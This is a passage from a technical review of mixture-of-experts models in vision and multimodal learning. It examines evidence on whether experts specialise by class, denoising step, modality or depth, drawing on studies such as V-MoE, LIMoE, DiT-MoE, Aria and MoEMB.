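V-MoE learned to predict labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning. A classifier's final layer separates the classes with a linear function, so training pushes the vectors of each class together in the layers just before it. The router's scores are linear too, so if the vectors already form clusters by class, even a router with arbitrary fixed weights might send most of a class to the same few experts. A comparison with such a router at the same depth would show how much of the pattern comes from training the router. Riquelme and colleagues' random routers don't provide this comparison, because they drew new scores for every patch, so the scores didn't depend on the clusters.

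Experts in small image classifiers can easily appear to specialise by class. *When Does Sparse MoE Help in Vision?* (2026) reports that five of a model's eight experts specialised clearly by class on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One expert received 96% of the automobiles. But with ten classes and a balanced load, each of the eight experts would get about 1.25 classes' worth of images, so any router that kept classes together would produce a similar pattern. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each expert covered more classes and the pattern was less sharp. The researchers noted that the expert assignments were not independent of how the classes clustered, but declined to treat the match as a measure of semantic specialisation. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) found that most experts were strongly linked to one or two classes, and that one or two experts served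 many classes.

Averaging over patches can also hide what an expert specialises in. An average weight of 0.1 for a class could mean that every patch gave the expert a weight of 0.1, or that a tenth of the patches gave it a weight of 1. In the second case, the expert might handle only one part of the object, such as a dog's eyes. Low weights could also hide differences between classes in the early layers. But the same measure did show an effect of position in those layers, so it would probably have shown a strong effect of class too.

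The routing weights do contain some information about which patches are useful, as a patch with a high weight tends to help with classification. Riquelme and colleagues tested Batch Prioritized Routing, which gives places first to the patches with the highest top weight. V-MoE-H/14 then remained competitive with an ordinary network while its experts processed only 15 to 30% of the patches. A similar reduction did much more harm when places were filled in the usual order.

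### Which layers benefit from experts

Han, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *ViMoE*, examined the effect of depth more systematically by adding experts to the last L of a network's 12 layers and varying L. They started from DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained on unlabelled images. They copied each feed-forward layer to make two, four or eight experts, then fine-tuned the model on labelled images. For classification, the router chose one expert for the whole image, based on a special token that summarises the image.

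The heat maps resembled those of V-MoE. With eight experts per layer, the routers in the last two layers sent each class fairly consistently to the same expert, while those in the shallow layers did not. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 83.1% without experts to 83.9% with eight experts in each of the last two layers, with the same number of parameters used per image. Adding experts to more layers eventually lowered accuracy. Han and colleagues suggest that shallow routers have too little information to choose well, and that splitting the training images among several experts makes those layers harder to train.

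An always-on shared expert removed most of this harm. The table gives results for eight routed experts per layer on CIFAR-100 and on ADE20K, where the model labels every part of a scene. For ADE20K, the router chose experts for each patch separately, and the score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Test | No experts | Last layer, routed only | Last layer, with shared | All 12 layers, routed only | All 12 layers, with shared |
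|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.6% | 52.9% | 91.5% |
| ADE20K, overlap score | 50.8 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 42.0 | 51.0 |

The shared expert mainly improves stability here. It prevents a collapse when too many layers have experts, but adds little when only the last layer does. It also adds computation. On ImageNet, a model with experts and a shared expert in each of the last two layers reached 84.2%, 1.1 points above the original network. An ordinary network with a second feed-forward layer in the same two places, and so the same number of active parameters, reached 83.6%. The extra computation may therefore account for about half of the improvement.

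Han and colleagues also propose a rule for how many expert layers a model needs. If each layer has N experts and uses one per image, L layers allow N^L paths. Accuracy levelled off at five layers of two experts (32 paths), three layers of four (64) and two layers of eight (64). They interpret these path counts as the number of groups into which ImageNet can usefully be divided. The rule is rough because it counts possible paths rather than the paths images take. If two layers of eight experts divide the images in the same way, they produce only eight groups.

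Routing a whole image to one expert could exaggerate the role of class, since a dog and the lawn around it go to the same expert. Han and colleagues compared whole-image routing with patch routing and found almost no difference in accuracy (84.2% and 84.1%, with eight experts in each of the last two layers). With patch routing, the average image used 14.3 of the 16 routed experts in those layers, much as Riquelme and colleagues found in V-MoE. On ADE20K, patches from objects of the same class mostly went to the same expert, even when they came from different images. This is better evidence for a division by subject than the whole-image averages because each patch has its own label, although the model had again learned from those labels.

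### Assigning classes to experts by design

If dividing experts by subject is useful, imposing that division should help. Daxberger, Weers and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Mobile V-MoEs*, using small models intended for devices with little computing power. They trained an ordinary network on ImageNet and recorded which classes it confused with each other. A clustering algorithm then divided the 1,000 classes into ten groups, which turned out to correspond to subjects such as dogs, birds, land vehicles, food and musical instruments. They trained a single router to recognise an image's group and send the image to that group's expert. These experts divide by subject because the model was designed that way. The useful evidence is therefore the comparison with other ways of routing, for which each image or patch used two of the ten experts.

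| Routing | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| No experts, similar computation | 71.70% |
| By image, random groups of classes | 69.22% |
| By image, learned without groups | 73.57% |
| By image, groups of related classes | 74.42% |
| By patch, learned without groups | 74.85% |

The model scored 5.2 points higher when each expert handled a group of related classes than when the groups were random. With random groups, it did worse than a model with no experts. Experts evidently benefit from receiving similar images. Some of the difference may come from the router, however, because a random group that mixes pugs, taxis and bananas is harder to recognise, so more images would go to the wrong expert.

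Patch routing without any groups gave the highest accuracy, though it needed up to 11.05 million parameters per image, against 6.31 million with groups of related classes. Daxberger and colleagues built those groups from a network's mistakes, and networks tend to confuse things that look alike, so the groups could work because their members share a subject or because they share an appearance.

The same experiments show how information about the subject builds up with depth. The router sits just before the expert layers, so adding more of these layers moves it closer to the input. It chose the correct group for 90% of images when 11 of the 12 layers came before it, 78% with six layers before it and 72% with four. Information about broad subjects was therefore available fairly early, at least to a router trained to detect it. With four layers before the router, the whole model was 6.2 points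 less accurate than one without experts.

### Training without labels

Models trained without labels provide a stronger test of the view, because their training doesn't reward separating the classes. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. One encoder compressed every image, and a router chose which of several small decoders, the experts, would reconstruct it. The images were simple hand-drawn sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, with 70,000 of each.

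The experts matched these categories quite well, with a reported correlation of 0.802, but the exceptions depended on the shape of the drawing. Cats drawn as a face alone went to the same expert as human faces. With 23 experts, the model had separate ones for horizontal, vertical and slanted pencils. Separating pencils by angle makes sense for redrawing them, although the angle doesn't change what the sketch shows.

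Nikolic and colleagues also trained a version whose router had to follow the true categories. Its reconstruction error was 16.6, compared with about 15.7 for the best model that chose its own division. The comparison is imperfect because the label-guided model had five experts and the other had about seven, but the model without labels did better at most numbers of experts. In Daxberger and colleagues' classifiers, however, routing by groups of related classes worked better than learned routing by image. The most useful division seems to depend on the task, and for reconstruction, appearance matters more than the object's category.

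Both results are consistent with the simpler principle that an expert does better with uniform inputs. Nikolic and colleagues trained a single decoder on all five categories and got an error of 24.0. When they trained it on one category at a time, with the same number of sketches, the average error was 18.4. However, the images were tiny and covered only five categories, and about half of the available experts went unused during training.

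In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) examined which natural photographs the experts received and what they computed from them. The model was trained by contrastive learning to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. It was a convolutional network, which builds up an image's features from small neighbouring areas. Its router sent each whole image to two experts from a pool of 4, 8 or 16.

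By the usual routing counts, individual experts received mostly animals or mostly inanimate objects, and the images with the highest routing scores for an expert often came from one class. To see what the experts responded to, Tangtartharakul and Storrs bypassed the router, sent every image through every expert, and looked for the images that produced the largest outputs. One expert appeared to respond most to deer. When they repeated the test with THINGS, a more varied collection of 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most to grainy, finely detailed images, whether or not they showed deer.

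THINGS comes with ratings on 66 dimensions derived from people's judgements of similarity, such as "animal-related", "metallic" and "long/thin". In the four-expert model, these dimensions explained 42 to 54% of the variation in routing scores but only 13 to 20% of the variation in the size of the experts' outputs. For one expert, the strongest predictor of routing was whether the object was related to animals, while the strongest predictor of output size was a fine-grained pattern. Routing scores were also not linearly related to output size.

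The size of an expert's output only partly describes what the expert does, and much of the variation in size remained unexplained. Forcing every image through every expert also tests experts on images that the router would normally send elsewhere. Tangtartharakul and Storrs therefore added a test of how well each expert's output separated one category from another. All four experts separated animate from inanimate categories, and their overall patterns were very similar. An expert that received mostly vehicles was not the only one that could tell vehicles apart.

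Tangtartharakul and Storrs then trained ten models of each size from different random starting points. Across these models, the experts fell into two clusters, one for animate, organic and irregularly textured images and the other for artificial and geometric ones. So a broad division by subject can reliably arise without labels. But living things and artefacts also differ in texture and outline, and the models may have used those differences. The models had only about 46 million parameters, and Tangtartharakul and Storrs caution that the results may not extend to large ones. They also point to earlier vision studies in which experts specialised by object size or by region of the image.

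### Experts in image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. Fei, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers to 16 Billion Parameters*, added experts to such a model and called the result DiT-MoE. It takes an ImageNet class as input and generates a picture of that class. They studied routing in a small version with 12 expert layers and eight routed experts in each. Every patch went to two of the routed experts and to shared experts that process every patch.

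Fei and colleagues counted how often patches went to each expert by class, position and denoising step. Routing depended on position and step but hardly varied across the 1,000 classes. It depended on position most clearly in the early layers, as in V-MoE. In the deeper layers, routing became more even and did not divide by class. Experts also specialised more in the early denoising steps, and routing became more uniform after about half the steps. Fei and colleagues relate this to the fact that a diffusion model settles the broad layout before the fine detail.

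The difference from V-MoE makes sense given the two tasks. A classifier has to predict the class, and its vectors contain more information about the class as they approach the output. DiT-MoE is given the class and has to predict how much noise to remove from each patch. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) adds that the distribution of patches shifts from step to step. The same position may hold almost pure noise at the first step and recognisable fur at the last, so the step can easily affect a patch's vector more than the class does.

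The finding about class is weakened, though, because the frequencies for each class are averages over all positions and all 250 steps. If one expert took more patches of dogs in the early steps and fewer in the late ones, the two differences could cancel out. A plot of class against expert at a single step would be a better test.

Fei and colleagues got better results with experts in only the deep half of the layers than in only the shallow half, which agrees with the findings for classifiers. Yet the deep layers of DiT-MoE showed no division by class, so experts can be useful in deep layers for reasons other than subject specialisation.

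The routing method also affects what specialisation can be observed. *EC-DIT* (2024), which uses expert-choice routing in an image generator, describes the routing as directing experts towards patches with significant visual patterns or textual information, and as adapting to the denoising step. Neither effect means that each expert has its own subject.

Subject matter can still be a good basis for dividing the work in a generator. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Routing Matters in MoE*, argue that ordinary routers fail to find such a division because neighbouring patches are so alike, which leads experts to learn similar things. They support this with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within classes, which was 19.3 for language-model tokens and 0.75 for image patches. The comparison favours text, because the language model received the names or labels of the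 classes, while the patches came from varied photographs that include background. Similar patches also can't be a general obstacle to using experts, since Liu and colleagues found that many routers designed for language models perform strongly in image recognition too.

The more persuasive evidence comes from changing the router. Wei and colleagues divided the ImageNet classes into broader groups, gave each group its own expert, and trained the router to recognise the group. A second version used no labels and assigned patches to experts by clustering similar vectors. Both versions generated better images than DiT-MoE with the same number of active parameters and a comparable total. Both also omitted the load-balancing loss, so routing could follow the groups even when this made the load uneven.

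The final model, ProMoE, again routes patches without labels. It gives each expert a learned reference vector, sends each patch to the expert whose vector is most similar, and uses an extra training loss to keep similar patches together and different experts apart. Diffusion models also run passes without a class or prompt to strengthen the effect of the prompt, and ProMoE has a separate expert for these passes. This part of the division depends on the patch's role in the generation process, regardless of what the image shows.

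## The view that images and text claim separate experts

A mixture-of-experts model that learns from both images and text usually sends them to partly different experts, even when the router receives no modality label. This view goes back to LIMoE, and later models with other training goals support it. It is less clear how much of the separation arises on its own. In LIMoE, a training setting largely determined how many experts handled text, and versions that spread text over all experts were just as accurate. Load balancing also affects the separation, especially when one modality supplies far more tokens than the other.

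### One network for images and captions

Models that match images with captions typically use two networks, one for each modality. In *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE*, Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2022) instead trained a single transformer on 3.6 billion web images and their text descriptions. Separate input layers turn image patches and word pieces into vectors of the same length, which then pass through the same attention layers, routers and experts. Each token goes to one expert (k = 1), and most versions have 32 experts in every second layer.

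The training is contrastive. For each batch, the model produces one vector per image and one per caption by averaging the final token vectors and applying a linear projection. If a_jk is the similarity between image j and caption k, divided by a learned scale factor, the loss for the matching pair j is

L_j = −½ log( exp(a_jj) / Σ_k exp(a_jk) ) − ½ log( exp(a_jj) / Σ_k exp(a_kj) )

The first term is small when image j is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption j is closer to its own image than to the other images. The trained model can classify an image "zero-shot", without further training, by turning the class names into captions and choosing the one closest to the image.

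The largest version, LIMoE-H/14, has 32 layers, 12 of them with experts. It uses 675 million of its 5.6 billion parameters for each token, and its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 84.1%. Most of the experiments used a smaller version, B/16, which divides each image into 196 patches.

### Why ordinary load balancing drops the text

Each caption in LIMoE takes up 16 tokens, including padding if it is short, while each image takes up 49 to 400. Mustafa and colleagues report 3 to 17 times as many image tokens as text tokens in their experiments, and about 27 times as many in the largest model.

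The first attempt used the balancing penalties from V-MoE. Experts for a single modality did form, but the router kept changing which experts it sent text to, and many text tokens were left without an expert. When most of the text goes to one expert, that expert soon reaches its capacity. In B/16, text makes up 16 of every 212 tokens, or 7.5%, while an even load for each of 32 experts is 3.1%. If capacity equals that even load, a single text expert could process at most about two fifths of the text, and less if image patches used some of its capacity.

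The penalties barely increase when text tokens are dropped, because they sum over all tokens regardless of modality and over 90% of the tokens are image patches. Mustafa and colleagues calculated that a router could bring the penalty on total softmax weight to within 0.5% of its minimum by spreading the image tokens perfectly across experts and dropping every text token. No expert would then process the captions that the model was supposed to match to images, even though the load would look balanced.

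### The local and global entropy losses

Their solution was to control the routing of each modality separately. For the n tokens of one modality, let p(x_i) be the router's softmax probabilities for token i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities over all n tokens. With H for entropy, H(p) = −Σ_e p_e log p_e, the two additional losses are

local loss = (1/n) Σ_i H(p(x_i))

global loss = max(0, τ − H(p̄))

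The local loss is low when the router clearly favours one expert for each token. The global loss is low when the tokens together use several experts. A case with two experts shows why text needs both losses.

| Routing of the text tokens | Average entropy per token | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Every token splits its weight evenly | log 2 | log 2 |
| Every token goes to expert 1 | 0 | 0 |
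| Half go to expert 1, half to expert 2 | 0 | log 2 |

The local loss alone permits the case in the second row, which occurred in training. All the text in one layer went to expert 11, which dropped even more tokens than before. Adding the global loss favours the case in the third row. With both losses, the routing became stable and the experts processed nearly all the text.

The threshold τ limits how far the global loss spreads tokens across experts. An even distribution over S experts has entropy log S, so the loss falls to zero once a modality uses S = e^τ experts evenly, or more than S unevenly. Mustafa and colleagues call S a "soft minimum". For text, S was 9 in most B/16 experiments and 4 in LIMoE-H/14.

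They tested more than a hundred combinations of losses. For each entropy loss, the table gives the best zero-shot accuracy among the combinations without it and among those with it.

| Loss | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Local, text | 53.3% | 56.2% |
| Global, text | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Local, images | 56.2% | 53.5% |
| Global, images | 56.0% | 56.2% |

Pushing each text token towards a single expert helped, but doing the same to image patches was harmful. The global loss made little difference for images because the patches already used almost all the experts.

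LIMoE also needed V-MoE's Batch Prioritized Routing, which gives places in the experts to the tokens with the highest routing weights first. Processing tokens in random order instead cut zero-shot accuracy from about 57% to 37.6%, and processing images first cut it to 17.8%. The local loss raises the routing weights of text tokens, so they usually get places early, although some image patches rank above them in later layers. The training procedure therefore supports text routing through both the entropy losses and the order of processing.

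### What the experts received

In a layer near the middle of LIMoE-H/14, some experts processed patches showing textures, hands, eyes, animals, food or doors. Other image experts responded to simpler features such as colours and lines. These are selected examples, so they don't show how much of each expert's input fits its description. They resemble the V-MoE results even though LIMoE learned mostly from captions rather than class labels. However, captions also name objects, so training still rewarded the model for recognising them.

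Only three or four experts per layer handled text in LIMoE-H/14. Mustafa and colleagues used a standard language tool to sort these experts' tokens into nouns, verbs, adjectives, prepositions and determiners. In layer 14, one expert processed nouns and adjectives but no verbs, prepositions or determiners. In layers 6 and 31, some experts processed every type. Many layers had an expert that mostly processed padding. Mustafa and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, partly because the model splits words into pieces that may go to different experts. The results are consistent with the view that language experts specialise by word and grammar, but they cover only very short texts and a few experts.

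In two smaller models with eight experts per layer, most experts handled both modalities. One reason, in the B/16 model, is that text made up only 7.5% of the tokens. An even load for each of eight experts is 12.5%, so an expert that took all the text would still need images to reach it. The soft minimum for text in this model was also six experts, so the losses pushed text towards most of the experts. When Mustafa and colleagues ran the other small model, B/32, on photographs and captions from a different collection, a few experts received only text, so how specialised an expert looks can depend on the data.

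The same arithmetic affects the text experts in LIMoE-H/14, where text makes up about 3.6% of the tokens and an even load for each of the 32 experts is 3.1%. Suppose four experts divide the text equally and every expert carries an even load. Images would still supply 71% of those four experts' input. But each of the four would receive 25% of all text tokens and only 2.3% of all image tokens, so text would make up about 92% of the two rates combined. The four would therefore be classed as image experts that also take some text if judged by raw counts, but as clear text experts if judged by rates.

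### How much of the separation emerged by itself

Mustafa and colleagues say that experts for each modality emerged "organically", because nothing in the design assigned experts to modalities. The separation itself did emerge this way, since it appeared before they added the entropy losses. But image patches and word pieces get their vectors from separate input layers, so a linear router can probably tell them apart from the start, even without a modality label.

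The number of text experts, in contrast, depended largely on the threshold. When Mustafa and colleagues varied τ for text, the model typically used about e^τ experts to serve most of the text. Images used almost all the experts whatever the image threshold. LIMoE-H/14 was trained with a soft minimum of 4 text experts and ended up with three or four, so its result is poor evidence that text naturally needs only a few.

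The threshold experiments also show that accuracy depends little on keeping text in a few experts. The table gives results for B/16 with 32 experts per layer. Each row covers seven runs with different image thresholds.

| Soft minimum of text experts | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8–54.4% |
| 2.5 | 16.7–53.5% |
| 4 | 21.9–55.7% |
| 6.5 | 55.0–56.6% |
| 9 | 56.1–57.0% |
| 12 | 56.6–57.7% |
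| 24 | 57.1–58.3% |
| 32 | 56.9–57.5% |

Training was often unstable at low settings, and accuracy hardly changed from 9 upwards. At a setting of 32, the global loss disappears only if text spreads evenly over every expert in the layer, which leaves no expert for images alone. Models trained at this setting did at least as well as those with nine text experts. Images became somewhat more concentrated as text spread out, so the experts may still have differed in how many images they received, but reserving most experts for images brought no visible benefit.

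In another experiment, Mustafa and colleagues rewarded separation directly by replacing the entropy losses with a mutual-information loss, which is lowest when knowing the expert reveals the modality. Zero-shot accuracy was 1.5% lower than with the usual losses. The difference is small, but there is no sign that a sharper division would have helped.

They also compared free routing with designs that impose a division. In one version, each modality had its own router but shared the same experts. Another had fixed pools of 5 experts for text and 27 for images. The table includes ordinary networks without experts for comparison.

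| Model | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| No experts, one network | 49.8% |
| No experts, one network per modality | 54.7% |
| Experts, one router | 56.9% |
| Experts, one router per modality | 56.8% |
| Experts, fixed pools for text and images | 56.8% |

The three versions with experts differ no more than repeated runs do. Free routing produced a division that worked as well as the fixed one, but letting experts process both modalities didn't improve on it. Fixed pools also trained more stably and needed no entropy losses. Mustafa and colleagues still preferred free routing, because fixed pools would be harder to extend to many modalities and tasks. Some later models, such as *MoST*, do use fixed pools. *MoST* also adds a shared expert that is always active, as a common pathway for speech and text.

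Replacing a single ordinary network with one for each modality raised accuracy by 4.9 points, which is most of LIMoE's 7.1-point advantage over the single network. Two networks have twice as many parameters, so the improvement could come from extra capacity as well as from keeping the modalities apart.

### Mixed experts without fusion

A mixed expert in LIMoE processes both image and text tokens but doesn't combine information from the two, because image tokens and text tokens never attend to each other. The model processes an image and its caption as separate inputs and compares only their final vectors. During a forward pass, the modalities affect each other only by competing for places in the same experts.

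Training on images and text adjusts the same weights in a mixed expert. The expert might learn an operation that is useful for both, such as strengthening the signal for "dog" whether it comes from an image of fur or from the word, but routing counts can't confirm this.

### Removing experts for one modality

Zero-shot classification processes class names and images in separate batches. If experts have specialised by modality, all the tokens in a text-only batch go to a few experts, which then overflow. Mustafa and colleagues avoided this by raising each expert's capacity to 16 times an even share of the load. They also tried keeping only the experts that each modality needs.

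For this test, the researchers took two small models with 32 experts per layer, one with a soft minimum of 4 experts for text and the other with a soft minimum of 9. In each layer, they ranked the experts by how much text each had processed near the end of training, then removed them starting with the least used. They did the same separately for images, and did not retrain the models in either case. Four experts per layer were enough to process the class names without much loss of accuracy. Removing image experts was more harmful, and nearly all of them were needed to cover the image tokens.

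The method of removing experts matters when many are removed. Recalculating the softmax over the remaining experts would make their weights larger than in training. Mustafa and colleagues got better results by calculating the softmax over all 32 experts and then ignoring the removed ones.

The result confirms that the other 28 experts were of little use for text in this model. But the number of experts needed to cover most of the text again varied with the threshold, and was around four in one model and nine in the other. The test also used short class descriptions, and a model that has to write or reason might depend on more experts.

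### Aria, a model that generates text

LIMoE left open whether the separation depends on contrastive training, in which the network never processes an image and its text together. *Aria* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that reads images and text in one sequence and generates text, so its text tokens can attend to the images. Each of its 28 layers has 64 routed experts and two shared experts that process every token. The router sends each token to six of the routed experts, again without a modality label.

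Aria also reverses the imbalance. It was trained first on 6.4 trillion tokens of text alone, then on another trillion tokens of text and 400 billion of multimodal data. Li and colleagues found that balancing every expert separately was too restrictive with so many experts, so they balanced the load between groups of eight instead. One expert can therefore receive many more tokens than another in its group.

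After the multimodal stage, they measured how often each expert was active for visual tokens (R_v) and for text tokens (R_t), using photographs, videos and pages from PDF files. Like the text share, the ratio R_v/R_t corrects for unequal numbers of tokens. A ratio of 50 corresponds to a text share of about 2%. Most layers had several experts that were much more active for visual tokens than for text tokens. In seven layers, a single expert specialised in all three kinds of visual input.

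Experts can evidently separate by modality in a generative model and when most of the data is text. However, each visual token also goes to five other routed experts and both shared ones, so a single visual expert does only part of the work in its layer. The order of training may also matter. The experts had already specialised in different parts of the text before training on images began, and the router may then have sent image tokens to experts that text used little. Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned to use its experts effectively, but they didn't test it with the visual experts removed.

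### Unequal numbers as a cause

Mustafa and colleagues asked whether text and images behave differently in LIMoE because they have unequal numbers of tokens or because of a more basic difference in routing. They tested part of this by changing the patch size, which changes the number of image tokens but not the images, while keeping captions at 16 tokens.

| Image tokens | Zero-shot accuracy, V-MoE penalties | Zero-shot accuracy, with entropy losses |
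|---|---|---|
| 16 | 26.8% | 40.7% |
| 49 | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| 81 | 28.9% | 54.1% |
| 196 | 17.5% | 57.2% |
| 324 | 40.8% | 58.1% |

The entropy losses raised accuracy by 14 points even when the modalities supplied equal numbers of tokens, so the imbalance can't be the only reason ordinary balancing fails. The improvement grew to 40 points at 196 image tokens but was only 17 points at 324. Results with the V-MoE penalties alone are erratic because training is unstable, so the exact pattern is uncertain. We also can't tell from these accuracies whether the experts separated less when the token counts were equal.

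Ge and colleagues propose that when image tokens are in the majority, a model can most easily even out the load by sending images to idle experts, some of which then receive almost nothing else. This explains why Kimi-VL lost most of its vision-exclusive experts without its balancing offsets, but not why it still had 53, 40 of which were also vision-exclusive with the offsets.

They also tested the mechanism by training Qwen3-VL on text alone for 1,200 steps. If balancing drives the separation, text should move into the vision-exclusive experts once there are no images to fill them. At the start, these experts received 2.7% of text assignments, whereas an even split would have sent them 11.8%. The figure rose to only 3.1% without a balancing penalty, 3.6% with a weaker penalty and 4.5% with a stronger one. It reached 11.3% with learned offsets like those in Kimi-VL. Only strong balancing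 therefore moved much text into the vision-exclusive experts. The offsets made text predictions slightly worse while they were active.

This experiment supports the idea that balancing can change how experts are divided between images and text, but it also shows that an existing division persists when balancing is weak. The experiment started with a trained model and updated only the routers and small additions to the experts, so it doesn't show how a router would divide images and text if it had never been balanced.

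*MoEMB* (2026) comes closer to that case. It describes a model with 256 experts in each of 40 layers, in which specialisation by modality appeared during contrastive training without a balancing penalty. However, that training started from an existing model, whose experts may already have been partly specialised by modality. The routing sample was also small, with 16 examples from each of ten categories.

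A majority of image tokens doesn't reliably produce a majority of image experts either. Image experts outnumber text experts in Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, but the reverse is true in Gemma 4. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer, trained from scratch to generate both text and images. It developed far more text experts than vision experts, although a penalty encouraged an even load. The paper attributes this to language benefiting more from additional parameters and vision benefiting more from additional data. If so, the number of experts for a modality would depend on how much it benefits from additional parameters as well as on how many tokens it supplies.

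### What later models add

Experts have continued to separate by modality in models with different designs and training goals. *MoTE* (2025) reports this separation in a model whose experts use very low-precision weights, and *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports it in models trained on text and images from the start. Marsili and colleagues found it in Qwen3-VL using equal numbers of text and image tokens, so unequal token counts in the measurement can't explain their result.

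The split also appears in HunyuanImage 3.0, an image generator whose developers started with a mixture-of-experts language model and trained it to understand and generate images. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) compares which experts text and image tokens use across 1,000 prompts, and finds that the two distributions differ more in deeper layers. The report suggests that dividing the modalities among experts may improve the model, but the routing counts alone don't test this.

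In several of these models, modality affects routing more than the task does. *MoTE* finds that routing stays much the same across question types. In *MoEMB*, photographs and videos use many of the same experts, whatever the task. But the model routes document pages differently from photographs, even though it receives both as images. An apparent split between images and text may therefore partly reflect what the images contain, which a sample of only photographs would not show.

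*Beyond Language Modeling* compares how often its model selected each expert when captioning images and when generating them. The two sets of rates had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer examined. The model also used mostly the same vision experts from the noisiest to the cleanest stage of generation. In DiT-MoE, by contrast, routing depended on the denoising step. One possible reason is that DiT-MoE handles only images, so its router does not have to separate modalities, but the two models also differ in many other respects.

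Information about the largest models is patchy. Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Positioning the Role of Mixture-of-Expert in Multimodal Learning*, note that public descriptions of Mistral Large 3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL give less detail about how their experts handle different modalities. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives more detail about a model that routes text, images, video and audio through one common pool of experts. Most of its experts strongly favour particular modalities, and text spreads over more experts than the other inputs do, whereas in LIMoE text used only a few. But a smaller group of experts in ERNIE 5.0 is repeatedly active for all four modalities.

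## The view that some experts come to serve every modality

Modality-general experts, routed experts that receive images and text at similar rates, tend to appear at particular depths. In two models with very different training, the router separates images from text in the early layers, sends them to many of the same experts in later layers, and separates them again at the end. Language models show a similar pattern across languages, and one study describes a small group of experts that serve almost every exam subject. These results are good evidence that different modalities often share experts. The cause is less certain, because some of the overlap could come from a few overloaded experts, tokens with little content, or the training objective.

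### How routing changes with depth in MoEMB

The most detailed counts come from *MoEMB*. The model turns each input into a single vector, called an embedding, so that a search system can find matching items by comparing vectors. An input can be text, a photograph, a video or a document page, together with a written instruction. The researchers started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a pretrained model for images and text. Each of its 40 layers has 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight, and one shared expert that every token uses.

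For the routing analysis, the researchers ran 16 samples from each of ten task categories through the model and recorded which experts the tokens used. They compared groups of inputs by their Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how differently two groups spread over the experts. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, the underlying divergence is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

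where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 when both groups use the experts in the same proportions and 1 when they have no expert in common. If images split evenly between experts 1 and 2 while text splits evenly between experts 2 and 3, it is 0.5. The distance is usually the square root of this value, or 0.71 in the example.

Averaged over all layers, the distance was 0.114 between groups of the same modality and 0.323 between groups of different modalities. Images and videos were 0.117 apart, less than the 0.136 between different groups of images. Grouping the inputs by type of task gave no detectable separation.

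The researchers also counted the experts that prefer one modality. If v and t are an expert's average shares of the routing mass from visual and text inputs, its preference is

π = (v − t) / (v + t)

The value of π runs from −1 for an expert that receives only text to 1 for one that receives only visual inputs. An expert counts as modality-preferring if π is above 0.5 or below −0.5, meaning that its share from one modality is more than three times its share from the other. This is equivalent to a text share below 25% or above 75%.

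| Layer | Divergence between modalities | Experts that prefer a modality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.339 (the peak) | 172 of 256 (67%) |
| 38 | 0.099 | 43 of 256 (17%) |
| 39 (the last) | rises again | not reported |

*MoEMB* describes the deep layers as converging on a compact group of shared experts. Four times as many experts prefer a modality in layer 4 as in layer 38. The comparison is persuasive because it uses the same samples, mixture of tokens and threshold for both layers, so none of these can explain the difference.

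It is less clear how complete the convergence is. The distance between modalities can't average 0.323 over all layers if it falls steadily from a peak of 0.339 to 0.099. The single-layer figures therefore probably measure something slightly different, perhaps how much the distance between modalities exceeds the distance within them, which averages 0.209. In that case, the 0.099 in layer 38 means that images and text still differ somewhat there. If 0.099 is the plain distance, they differ no more than two groups of the same modality usually do.

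The count of experts also doesn't show how much processing each one does. If a small group does most of the processing in layer 38, many of the other 213 experts without a strong preference may be nearly unused.

The researchers' experiments on saving computation give some further support. They trained a gate that lets tokens skip the routed experts. Text skipped them more often than other inputs did in early layers, but the rates became similar in deep layers. In another experiment, which stopped the network early, matching one image to another stopped improving after 4 of the 40 layers, whereas searches that combined images with text needed many more. Tasks that involve both modalities therefore seem to depend more on the layers where the modalities share experts. However, the difference may also arise because those tasks are harder and because a separate vision network processes the images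 before the first of the 40 layers.

### Models trained on images and text from the start

In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Mustafa Shukor and his co-authors trained a model from scratch, without a separate vision network. A single linear layer turns image patches into vectors, and the model learns to predict the next word. It has about one billion active parameters and 24 layers, with eight experts per layer and k = 1. They trained it with a load-balancing loss on 300 billion tokens of image captions (45%), web documents that mix text with images (45%) and plain text (10%).

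The researchers measured each expert's specialisation as 1 minus the entropy of its mix of text and images, then averaged the scores over each layer. An even mix scores 0 and a single modality scores 1, but the scale is far from linear. An expert with a text share of 95% scores 0.71, while one with 75% scores only 0.19. An expert right at MoEMB's threshold for preferring a modality would therefore look mostly shared by this measure.

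The first layer had the most experts that served a single modality. The specialisation score then fell with depth and rose again in the last layers. The researchers found this pattern both in captions and in documents that mix text with images. These sources contain different proportions of text and image tokens, so a particular proportion is unlikely to explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent higher-level features, which are more likely to apply to both modalities.

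Load balancing would force a little sharing in this model anyway. Images supply about 54% of the training tokens, so if the load were even, text would fill 3.65 of the eight experts and at least one expert would have to take both modalities. But this arithmetic is the same in every layer, so it can't explain why the middle layers share more than the first and last ones.

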